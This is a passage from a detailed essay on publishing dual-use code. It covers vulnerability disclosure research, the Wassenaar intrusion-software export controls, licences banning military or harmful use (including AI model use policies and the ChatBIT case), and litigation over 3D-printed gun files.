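| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell defenders selectively |

Swire attributes the difference between computing and warfare to how many times an attacker can try. A hidden trap at an army base works best against the first people to walk into it. A firewall, an encryption method or a mass-market program faces repeated, easy attacks, and the attacker can learn from each one, so secrecy soon stops working. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, went further in *Security & Obscurity*, a 2004 exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, arguing that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, which he can attack as often as he likes. Swire replied that attackers often lack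 continuous access to software on somebody else's system. This is true of a bank's private server, but Aitel is right about anything that people can download.

Disclosure also helps defenders more when nobody can reach them privately. An army can identify its units, tell them about a weakness and order them to correct it. A free program's developer usually does not know who runs it and has no authority over them, so only a public announcement can reach them all. Swire's model therefore supports publication most strongly for mass-market and free software, though he warns that secrecy is useful more often than open source advocates admit.

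*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, pointed out that Swire's model ranks factors as high or low without giving numbers. The model therefore cannot show how long a vendor should have before a flaw is published. It does explain why timing matters, since a flaw can change category. Publishing the details before a patch exists helps attackers, and most users can do little with them. Once a patch exists, users need to know to install it.

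### What studies of disclosure found

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether publicity makes vendors act. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked flaws, and compared how quickly vendors produced patches. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open source vendors patched faster than closed source ones, and both responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw.

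The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that analyses software data, re-examined Arora and colleagues' data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. It plotted how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws survived before a patch appeared. A fair comparison has to allow for severity and the involvement of CERT/CC, which Arora and colleagues found also affected patching speed. The data are also old. Many companies now pay researchers to report flaws privately, and the threat of publication may matter less to them.

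*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that researchers disclosed fully with attacks on flaws that they disclosed through limited channels. Fully disclosed flaws had a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks on them spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. Full disclosure therefore appears to lead to both earlier patches and more attacks. Which effect matters more depends largely on how soon users install the patches.

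*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a mathematical model of when to disclose a flaw. A public body sets the period of secrecy, and the vendor, knowing when the details will come out, decides how fast to work on a fix. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure with a deadline, since users have no protection while they wait if the flaw is published immediately, and the vendor has little reason to hurry without a deadline.

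### Attack tools that anyone can download

Anderson's result concerns the program under attack, where attackers and defenders compete to find the same flaws. It does not show that publishing an attack tool helps both sides equally. The case for publishing such tools rests on penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses. Metasploit, an open source collection of exploits, lets small firms do this without writing exploits themselves, but it saves intruders the same work. Advocates of open-weight AI models later made a similar argument about the benefit to defenders.

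An open source licence cannot let defenders use a tool and forbid attackers from using it, because such a licence may not restrict use. Laws against computer intrusion still apply, but they do little to stop criminals in countries that do not prosecute them.

Mirai, a malicious program first seen in 2016 that took over poorly secured internet-connected devices, is a clear example of harm from published attack code. SecurityWeek reports that the release of its source code led to copycat versions, which exploited further flaws to infect more devices. Its activity surged again in 2018, and new variants were still appearing in June 2019. The published code could also help defenders recognise Mirai, but nobody needed to run it to test a network, so it was much less useful to defenders than Metasploit.

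In October 2018 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly described five publicly available tools that they had seen attackers use in incidents around the world. Their report shows that attackers use such tools, but not how often or whether the attackers would have succeeded without them. The disclosure studies do not answer those questions, because they track flaws and not the tools that attackers choose.

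### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls added some hacking and surveillance technology to their control list. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the decision to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya, and campaigners pressed the British government to act. Britain and France then negotiated the new controls.

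The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and either to extract data or to make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The controls were aimed at the kind of toolkit that firms such as Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies. They had some effect on this market even before the United States adopted them. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French firm that sold exploits for unknown flaws, announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

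Security researchers objected that defensive work often uses the same techniques. Researchers may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and security products may alter how a running program behaves in order to monitor it. The definition described what code does, regardless of who uses it or whether the computer's owner has agreed.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* proposed requiring a licence to export penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" from the United States to any country except Canada. Officials would by default refuse licences for products that could exploit zero-day flaws, which the vendor does not yet know about. They could also demand source code from applicants.

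These rules would have given researchers a legal reason to prefer full disclosure to coordinated disclosure, even though full disclosure exposes more users. An American who privately sent a German company a working account of a flaw in its product might have needed a licence, but she could have posted the same account on a public website without one because of the publication exclusion.

The same exclusion gave open source tools some protection. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gave Metasploit as an example of a tool that might need an export licence. In the United States, commercial editions and unpublished exploits were more likely to need one than source code that anyone could download.

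BIS received almost 300 comments, according to the rule's history in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. Many commenters complained that the definitions were too broad, that licences would burden legitimate trade, and that the controls on technology could cripple research. BIS dropped the proposal, and American negotiators returned to the Wassenaar Arrangement to seek narrower wording. They failed to win agreement in December 2016 but succeeded a year later.

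The members made three main changes in December 2017:

- They narrowed the controls on hardware and software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software. The earlier text had covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- They exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.
- They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

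Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, welcomed the changes. Hinck was more cautious, noting that the definition of intrusion software was still broad and might cover legitimate tools outside the exempt activities.

The United States adopted the revised controls in an interim rule that took effect in March 2022, and BIS amended it that May. Most exports now need no individual licence because they qualify for a general exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or, in most cases, government users in states such as China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. One company objected that its staff would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government. BIS conceded that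 this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement.

Officials can apply these conditions to a private sale, because the seller knows who the customer is, but not to a public download. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that publicly available software and technology related to intrusion software are outside the EAR. The FAQs also warn that offensive military exploits may fall under the ITAR, which have a narrower publication exclusion.

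## Licences that forbid military or harmful use, 2002 to 2026

The Wassenaar negotiators reworded export law to separate attackers from people who defend computers. Some programmers have tried to draw a similar line by restricting use in their software licences. Software under such a licence is not free or open source, because freedom 0 allows use for any purpose and the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on fields of use. Most of these programmers knew this and accepted it. They disagree with the free software movement about whether a licence can restrain an army or a secret police force, and whether programmers should try.

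### Human rights terms and a clause from Asimov

Hacktivismo, a group of hackers and human rights activists linked to the American hacker collective Cult of the Dead Cow, wrote software for people living under censorship. *Hackers Fight Censorship, Human Rights Violations* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the group released the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement (HESSLA) in November 2002. Like the GPL, the licence requires people who distribute modified versions to publish the source code. It forbids anyone to use the program "to violate or infringe any human rights", to monitor individuals or to censor published information. It also excludes all governments and institutions with "any policy or practice" of violating human rights, whatever their purpose in using the program. Modified versions may not contain spyware, back doors or weak encryption.

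The ban on monitoring has no exception for police with a warrant, and on a literal reading few governments could use the software at all. To stay within American law, Hacktivismo also included an export clause, which forbade anyone who got its software directly from the group to send it to nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and four other embargoed states. This kept the software from many of the people under repressive governments whom the group wanted to help.

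Hacktivismo accepted that American copyright law lets an author control the copying of a program but not the running of it, so it relied on contract law. Anyone who uses the software accepts the contract, and nobody may give a copy to a person who has not accepted it. Hacktivismo's press release, *License To Chill*, explains that victims of abuse who sue a foreign government usually lose because of sovereign immunity, the rule that protects states from other countries' courts. Under HESSLA, a government that uses the software in a project that violates human rights gives up that immunity, and users can sue it without waiting for Hacktivismo to act.

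The GNU Project's *The HESSLA's Problems* condemns the same abuses but calls the restrictions "either unnecessary or ineffective". It argues that the ban on spyware is unnecessary because the GPL already lets someone find the spyware in the source code and publish a clean version, and that the ban on use by abusive governments is ineffective because they can use other programs or declare themselves exempt. It adds that a copyright licence cannot restrict use under American law, but this does not address Hacktivismo's reliance on contract.

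Hacktivismo objected to the first point by imagining police putting GPL code into a secret surveillance tool. Without the tool's source code, nobody outside could prove the copying, so the GPL would not help. HESSLA would not help either, because the police would also hide their use of the code. Hacktivismo seems to have had modest hopes for HESSLA outside its own projects, since it advised most other authors to choose the GPL.

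In 2006 the developers of GPU, a program that linked volunteers' computers into a cluster over the Gnutella file-sharing network, added a much shorter restriction to the GPL. Under this one sentence, nobody may run or modify the program "to harm any human being" or "through inaction permit any human being to be harmed". The wording comes from the first of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Tiziano Mengotti, one of the two lead developers, told the journalist Tina Gasperson that he meant it to prevent military use, because open source systems can steer warplanes and rockets. He compared it to the rule against commercial use of amateur radio, which almost all operators respect. Amateur radio operators, however, need a government licence that they can lose.

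The clause does not mention the military. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* suggested that somebody who put the code in a pacemaker would break the terms if a bug made the device fail. Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* asked whether an army could still use the program to model nuclear explosions peacefully. The clause could therefore restrict a maker of medical devices but not a weapons laboratory. It also made the project's code harder to combine with other free software. The Free Software Foundation, which holds the copyright in the GPL's text, lets people reuse its terms under another name, but warns that a modified licence is almost certainly incompatible with the GPL, which means programmers cannot combine code under the two licences.

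Even the project's other lead developer, Rene Tegel, who shared the sentiment, was not sure that it belonged in a licence. He disliked the Dutch military for killing people and costing money, but was grateful to the allied armies that had freed his country from the Nazis.

### Stallman's argument for an unlimited freedom 0

Stallman told Gasperson that developers have no right to use software restrictions to control what other people do, but he did not dismiss the GPU clause as legally void. He makes the full argument in his essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*.

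Stallman begins by arguing that an author must rely on the courts, and therefore the state, to enforce a licence. A state that tortures people will ignore a licence that forbids torture, and if the author sues, the state will find a legal excuse. American courts have dismissed suits by torture victims because their treatment was a national security secret, and Stallman expects that they would dismiss a programmer's suit too. Businesses with powerful lobbies can also find excuses. Like Perens, he sees no need for a licence term against an ordinary crime such as fraud.

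Stallman then considers private activities, where a court might enforce a licence's ban on certain uses, but people disagree about which uses are wrong. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to any animal with a backbone, whereas Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He rejects a "no military use" term because people disagree about that too. He is not a pacifist, and he condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back. He has supported efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software, which they can check for back doors.

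If the movement accepted one author's restriction, it would have to accept other people's, and the restrictions would add up. An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. One might forbid meat processing, another might forbid only the processing of pigs, and a third might allow only kosher food. For each task, a user would have to check the licences of her program and every component it uses. Stallman thinks most people would give up and use proprietary software.

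Finally, he argues that developers should not have this power even if it worked. He says nobody would accept a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write, even though someone could use it to sign an order to torture a dissident. He applies the same reasoning to text editors, compilers and kernels (the core of an operating system).

He does leave developers one form of control, the choice of what a program can do. They have no duty to write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. The programmer with the cycling drone could leave out the code that follows moving objects, though other people could still add it themselves.

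Stallman's first and last points are consistent if some users obey licences more than others, though a term that nobody can enforce may seem to give its author no power over anyone. A torturing state ignores the licence, while a hospital or a university reads it and complies, so the burden falls mainly on people the author had no quarrel with. This is a good argument against a licence term banning torture, but a less convincing one against a term banning weapons work. Arms manufacturers also have legal departments and so may comply, and a pacifist may want to keep her code from them as much as from a hostile army.

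The pen comparison, like the argument about power that Stallman made with Kuhn, works less well for a targeting program than for a general tool. Stallman would presumably tell the author of a targeting program not to write it, but that advice comes too late for someone whose harmless program turns out to be useful for targeting.

The worry about accumulating restrictions has some basis, because restrictions can conflict even within a single licence. The *Do No Harm License* explicitly lists warfare and weapons manufacturing, along with gambling, tobacco and nuclear energy. Another part of the licence is directed against organisations that frustrate action to curtail fossil fuels. A company that builds reactors to replace coal plants could breach the first provision while serving the aim of the second.

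### The Hippocratic License and the value of refusing

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, released the Hippocratic License in 2019. Its first version barred uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of "underprivileged individuals or groups".

Bruce Perens replied in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*. He doubted that a court would enforce such a term in a way that changed a violator's behaviour, and pointed out that many of the worst offenders are states, which are often beyond the reach of copyright law. He also thought the wording contradicted itself, because the losers of any war become underprivileged and the licence would therefore forbid even a war to free the oppressed. He offered to support Ehmke if she lobbied for better laws instead.

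By the end of October 2019 the licence's text had changed. Third Bit's *First Do No Harm* (2019), a blog post announcing that a small programming project had adopted the licence, quotes a version without the word "underprivileged". This version forbids harm to individuals or groups only where the harm violates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The change meets part of Perens's objection and offers an answer to the question of whose ethics a licence should contain. The Organization for Ethical Source, which now publishes the licence, says that its standards come from international agreements that the vast majority of countries have accepted.

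Relying on shared standards makes the licence less able to exclude armies. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not forbid war or military service, so a defence ministry that says it fights lawfully can claim to comply. Authors who want to exclude every army have to go beyond what governments have agreed, which again means imposing a view that many of their users reject.

Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License gives victims of human rights abuses a right to sue when the abuse also breaks the licence, so that enforcement does not depend on the software's author. The Organization for Ethical Source admits that some clauses are experimental and that no court has tested the licence. If a court strikes out one clause, the others are meant to survive. The usual remedy would be an order to stop using the software. The lawyers who wrote version 3.0 offer software authors free advice but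 do not bring lawsuits for them, so a volunteer whose code turned up in a surveillance system would need to find the money for a lawsuit elsewhere.

Some supporters defend these licences even if nobody ever wins a lawsuit over them. Russ Nelson, a founding board member of the Open Source Initiative and a pacifist, told Gasperson that people who feel strongly about war sometimes do things they know to be ineffectual, to make clear that they will not directly support it. On this view, the term is valuable as a refusal, much as a conscientious objector refuses to fight without expecting to end the war. Stallman's argument about enforcement does not apply to this defence, but his argument about accumulation does, because the refusal still burdens other users. An author could avoid that burden by stating her objection alongside an ordinary free licence, though the statement would not bind anyone.

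Third Bit's *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) makes the more practical case that if a major project adopted the licence, companies would have to declare publicly that they were not violating human rights. It compares the licence to laws against discrimination in hiring, which people also called unenforceable but which make offenders think twice. The comparison is only partly apt, since public agencies and rejected applicants can enforce those laws. The piece calls adoption by a major project a pleasant daydream, and the idea depends on a program that companies could not easily replace.

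He also argues, as Hacktivismo had, that the GPL imposes conditions too, but ones that programmers of the 1980s were comfortable with. Both kinds of licence use copyright to promote a political aim. But the GPL's conditions apply when somebody distributes the program, and anyone may run it for any purpose without accepting them, whereas the Hippocratic License sets conditions on running the program.

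The ethical source movement's best reply is to Stallman's last point. The Organization for Ethical Source asks developers to consider the people a program affects as well as those who run it. A person under drone surveillance does not use the drone's software, so the four freedoms do nothing for her. Free software supporters can agree that she has a claim against the drone's operator but deny that the software's copyright holder should press it.

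### Use restrictions on AI models

Use restrictions stayed rare in ordinary software, but developers of AI models adopted them more widely. In 2022 BigScience, an open research collaboration, published BLOOM, a large language model it had trained, under a new Responsible AI License (RAIL). Under the terms dated 19 May, users "agree not to use the Model or Derivatives of the Model" in thirteen listed ways. Anyone who passes the model on must include the restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable provision. The restrictions also cover models trained to imitate BLOOM, including by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They do not apply to the code published with the model.

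None of the thirteen terms in BigScience (2022) mentions the military. They forbid use for the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes", as well as for medical advice, defamation and fully automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights. Under these terms, an army could use BLOOM to summarise supply reports, but a police force could not use it to predict crimes. The terms would probably cover some military work indirectly. The ban on false information meant to harm others would apply to propaganda operations, and the ban on harming people because of their predicted characteristics might apply to a system that picks targets from patterns of behaviour.

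*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) examines who could enforce a licence from the same family. If BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the company's version to harass a stranger online, the licence does not make clear whether the stranger or BigScience can sue the harasser, or whether BigScience can sue the company for failing to act. HESSLA and version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License had already addressed this by naming people other than the author who may sue.

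AI developers can also train a model to refuse requests. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many say they use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a model less likely to produce what their policies forbid. In this method, people's ratings of the model's answers steer its training. Training a model to refuse resembles Stallman's advice to leave out features one disapproves of, but it covers only what the developers chose to cover. Meta's report on its Llama 2 model lists crime, hateful content and unqualified professional advice as targets of this training, but not military work, which Meta's use policy forbids.

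### ChatBIT and the American exception

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, a few months after the weights of its first Llama model leaked. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* binds anyone who accesses or uses the model. Under activities that risk death or bodily harm, it forbids use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for anything controlled under the ITAR. Meta called Llama open source, but Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, noted that its terms do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

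On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used the model for military purposes anyway. According to the report, as carried by The Japan Times (2024), six researchers from three institutions had described their work in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's army. The researchers adapted the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. Mobile World Live adds that they trained it on military data, and that Meta rejected the allegation.

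The case supports Stallman's first point. Researchers working for a state did what the licence forbids, and Meta had no obvious court in which to stop them. Meta also could not have discovered the breach from the model, because, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of a model once somebody has downloaded it. The public knows about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" (quoted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). RSIS (2025), in a commentary on ChatBIT, also describes enforcing Meta's ban as a challenge.

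There is less evidence of what the breach achieved. Reuters described a tool for potential military applications, not a system in service. A paper about a prototype does not show that the army gained anything it could not have got from another model.

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the American military. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that it would be available to government agencies and contractors working on national security. *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) counted more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir. Meta reportedly extended the permission to security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (BOOM, *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting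 Policy*). Meta had probably planned the change before the Reuters report, since lining up so many partners would take longer than three days, though the timing suggests a response.

Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to the use policy, but Meta did not write the exception into the policy. Its later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban on military use and contains no exception for American agencies. In August 2026 Meta's FAQ page still had instructions for government agencies and their partners to email a detailed request if the policy forbade their intended use, and Meta promised there to consider each request separately.

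The evidence from Llama is mixed on whether use restrictions work. Lockheed Martin and the other firms got Meta's approval, which suggests that the ban had constrained companies that take contracts seriously. It may also have deterred people who read the policy and chose another model, since they would have left no trace. But the ban held back American contractors without stopping researchers at China's Academy of Military Science. Meta is unlikely to have wanted that result, since it calls American leadership in AI one of the benefits of its releases.

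Stallman and Perens both complain that a ban on military use treats all wars alike. A copyright holder who grants exceptions one at a time can distinguish between armies, which a fixed clause cannot do. But a company then decides by email which armies may use a widely distributed program, and Stallman thinks developers should not have this kind of power. Opponents of military use also cannot rely on such a ban, since whoever controls the copyright can waive it. An author who released her own code under one could count on it only while she kept the rights.

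### Use policies in 2026

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. They looked at each model's card, the page that describes it, and at its licence:

| Terms | Share of the 500 models |
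|---|---|
| Some explicit licence | 85.0% |
| A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

Readers of the model card would therefore find no use policy for most popular open-weight models. At most 21.2% of the models ban military use, and the share is probably lower because some use policies, such as BLOOM's, do not mention armies. The figures count each model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

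Developers also combine their terms in confusing ways. The Chinese company Alibaba mostly uses Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models, which make up nearly a fifth of the 500. Alibaba has also announced a usage policy, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. They argue that Apache 2.0, which grants broad, unconditional rights, often overrides a separate policy of this kind. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has published some models under its own agreement, which lists use restrictions. Its distilled models carry the MIT licence together with the terms of whichever model they started from, so their users already have to do some of the checking that Stallman predicted.

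Even a clearly written policy may not bind anyone. A person who downloads a model without agreeing to anything may have no contract with its developer, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Copyright may not help either, because it protects human authorship, and Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to extend it to model weights, which a training process produces, than to source code. If the weights have no copyright, the developer has little to withhold from someone who ignores the licence. Hacktivismo's idea that use alone amounts to agreement would face the same doubts.

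Chae and colleagues recommend licences written for open-weight models, with standard use policies built in. A single agreed list of prohibited uses would ease the accumulation of restrictions that worried Stallman, since users would have only one set of rules to learn. Someone would still have to decide whether the list should include military use, and developers who sell to defence ministries are unlikely to agree with those who refuse to.

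## Files for printing guns, 2012 to 2026

Defense Distributed, a Texas group that began in 2012, wanted to make a weapon available to anyone, and it described this aim in the language of open source. Its leader, Cody Wilson, was a law student at the University of Texas. According to Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun*, the group raised $20,000 for an open source "Wiki Weapon", a gun that people could make on a 3D printer. When Thingiverse, a popular site for printable designs, removed its gun files in December 2012, Wilson helped launch DEFCAD to host them. In March 2013 the group advertised DEFCAD as "unblockable" and promised "no takedowns, ever".

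Stallman's view of printable patterns implies that Wilson owed the four freedoms to anyone who received his files, but had no duty to release the files.

### The Liberator and the State Department's letter

In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. By the group's own count, they were downloaded more than 100,000 times in two days. The figure is a better measure of curiosity than of guns printed, since nobody knows how many downloaders owned a printer or used the files.

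The State Department intervened within days. TechRadar's *3D gun blueprints downloaded 100,000 times, US gov orders take down* reported that officials wanted the group to remove the files for the Liberator and nine other components while the department reviewed whether the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) covered the files. In a letter quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*, officials told the group to "treat the above technical data as ITAR-controlled" until the department decided.

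Wilson complied, and on 9 May the group announced that DEFCAD had "gone dark", as NHPR's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013) reported. He told Forbes that removing all the data from public access might be "an impossible standard". Copies had already reached file-sharing sites such as the Pirate Bay.

The department took until June 2015 to decide. According to Lawfare, it found that the ITAR covered six of the original files and several newer ones that Defense Distributed had submitted. Like Bernstein, the group got its answer only after it sued.

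### The lawsuit and the settlement

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, filed their suit in May 2015. They claimed violations of the First, Second and Fifth Amendments, which protect speech, the right to bear arms and due process. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have let them post files while the case continued.

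According to *The Right to Share Arms?*, a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable injury, that this injury outweighs the harm the order would do to the other side, and that the order will not damage the public interest. The district court refused Defense Distributed's request because it thought national security outweighed the group's interest in its constitutional rights. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority relied on the balance of harms and the public interest, according to Justia's summary, *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016). It did not decide whether the files were speech.

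The majority gave great weight to the fact that nobody can undo publication. If the court let the group post files and the government later won, the files would "remain online essentially forever", according to a passage quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016). If the court refused and the group later won, the group would have lost some years of publishing. This reasoning favours the government in almost every dispute over online files, however weak its evidence of danger. According to Weinberg's *An Early Look at How Courts Think About Exporting*, the dissenting judge, Edith Jones, examined the government's evidence in this case and found it lacking. The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2017. In *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the judges who wanted a rehearing complained of a publisher "effectively muzzled for over three years". The Supreme Court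 declined to take the case in January 2018.

The government then gave up a position it had successfully defended for three years. In a settlement announced in July 2018, which ended Wilson's lawsuit, the State Department agreed to let the group publish its files, to change the rules, and to pay about $40,000 of the group's legal costs. Several states immediately sued in Seattle, and on 31 July, the day before the files were due to become generally available, a federal judge blocked the department from carrying out the agreement. In November 2019 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not adequately explained why it had changed its view of the danger.

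### The move to the Commerce Department

In January 2020 the Trump administration moved most non-military firearms, with their software and technical data, from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. The commercial export rules, the EAR, normally exempt published files, so the gun files would have become exempt as soon as somebody posted them. The Commerce Department prevented this with a special provision, which was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR.

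The provision covers machine-ready files posted on the internet for a firearm, or for its frame or receiver (the part that American law treats as the gun itself). International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that officials treat the posting as a release to every country, so the person posting needs a licence. Exporters usually seek permission to send an item to a particular customer, whereas permission to post a gun file would have to cover everyone with an internet connection.

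Publishing an encryption program's source code usually frees it from export control, but further publication does not free a gun file. The provision is a rare case in which American export law restricts already public information because of what people could make with it.

The Commerce Department's rule is also narrower than the State Department control it replaced, which claimed to cover technical data in general. *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations* notes that posting a file requires a licence only if the file is ready for direct insertion into a machine. A drawing that somebody must first convert does not need one. Everytown, a gun-control group, calls the provision inadequate in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*. This is a reasonable objection, because converting a design for a machine is a routine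 step in all 3D printing. But a rule that covered every drawing would also cover engineering textbooks and patents.

States sued again, and an injunction kept the files under the State Department's rules for another year. According to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021), the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 27 April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) dates the full transfer to 26 May, when the ruling took effect.

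### New Jersey and the test for code as speech

Export law does not stop an American from sending a gun file to another American, so some states passed laws of their own. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable gun files for the state's residents. The group took its files down and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). That November the state made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make one. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reports that a 2022 amendment raised the grade of the offence.

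Defense Distributed put its files back on its website in 2020. The site's founders advertised it as unblockable, but it now screens people who ask for the files, as a cautious exporter would. It refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. It cannot control what approved visitors do with their copies.

The group went to court in Texas to challenge New Jersey's actions, and courts in the two states spent years disputing which should hear the case. New Jersey's federal court kept the case and dismissed it in 2023. On 12 February 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal.

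The judges distinguished whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code at all from whether it protects covered code against a particular law. Defense Distributed argued that all code is covered. The judges replied that code can be, but that whoever claims coverage must show that the restricted use communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is not covered.

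They mainly disputed the comparison of code to a musical score in *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit's encryption ruling. They argued that a score has no use except expression, while code can make a machine act without informing anyone. They added that an act does not become speech merely because it could teach something, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that kicking somebody in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of kicking somebody in the shins. They also pointed to rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, although charts are full of information.

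The Third Circuit told lower courts to consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it conveys. It found support in *Bernstein*, where the withdrawn opinion had relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas. It also cited the Second Circuit's *Corley* (2001), in which the judges accepted that programmers communicate through code but still let the government restrict a program because it unlocked DVDs.

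Defense Distributed lost because its complaint contained almost no facts to which the court could apply this test. The complaint listed file formats without explaining which ones New Jersey's law covered or what they conveyed, and it contained little more than the assertion that the files expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter." The district court had offered the group a chance to add details, but the group declined.

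The judges expressly left open whether design files are speech, and the answer may differ from one file to another. An engineer can open an editable design, measure it, criticise it and change it, much as she would a blueprint. Defense Distributed described its files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, which is a fair description of editable designs. It is less convincing for a file already prepared for a machine, since such a file is usually read by a printer rather than a person. The federal export provision makes roughly the same distinction. Hobbyists who discuss and improve each other's designs could supply the evidence of expression that the complaint lacked. Even if the First Amendment covered the files, the state could still argue, as the government did in *Corley*, that it is regulating what the file does.

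Each side has overstated the result. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* presents the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict such files. The court did not go that far, because it never weighed New Jersey's reasons for the law. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames "legal technicalities", but the requirement to show that code is expressive is a substantive rule that will bind later publishers of code in three states. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) observes that technology companies can now claim protection for their code in those states if judges consider it expressive enough.

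The court refused a rehearing in April. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" and argues that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey at first waived its right to reply. The justices asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices' request shows some interest in the case but does not mean the Court will hear it.

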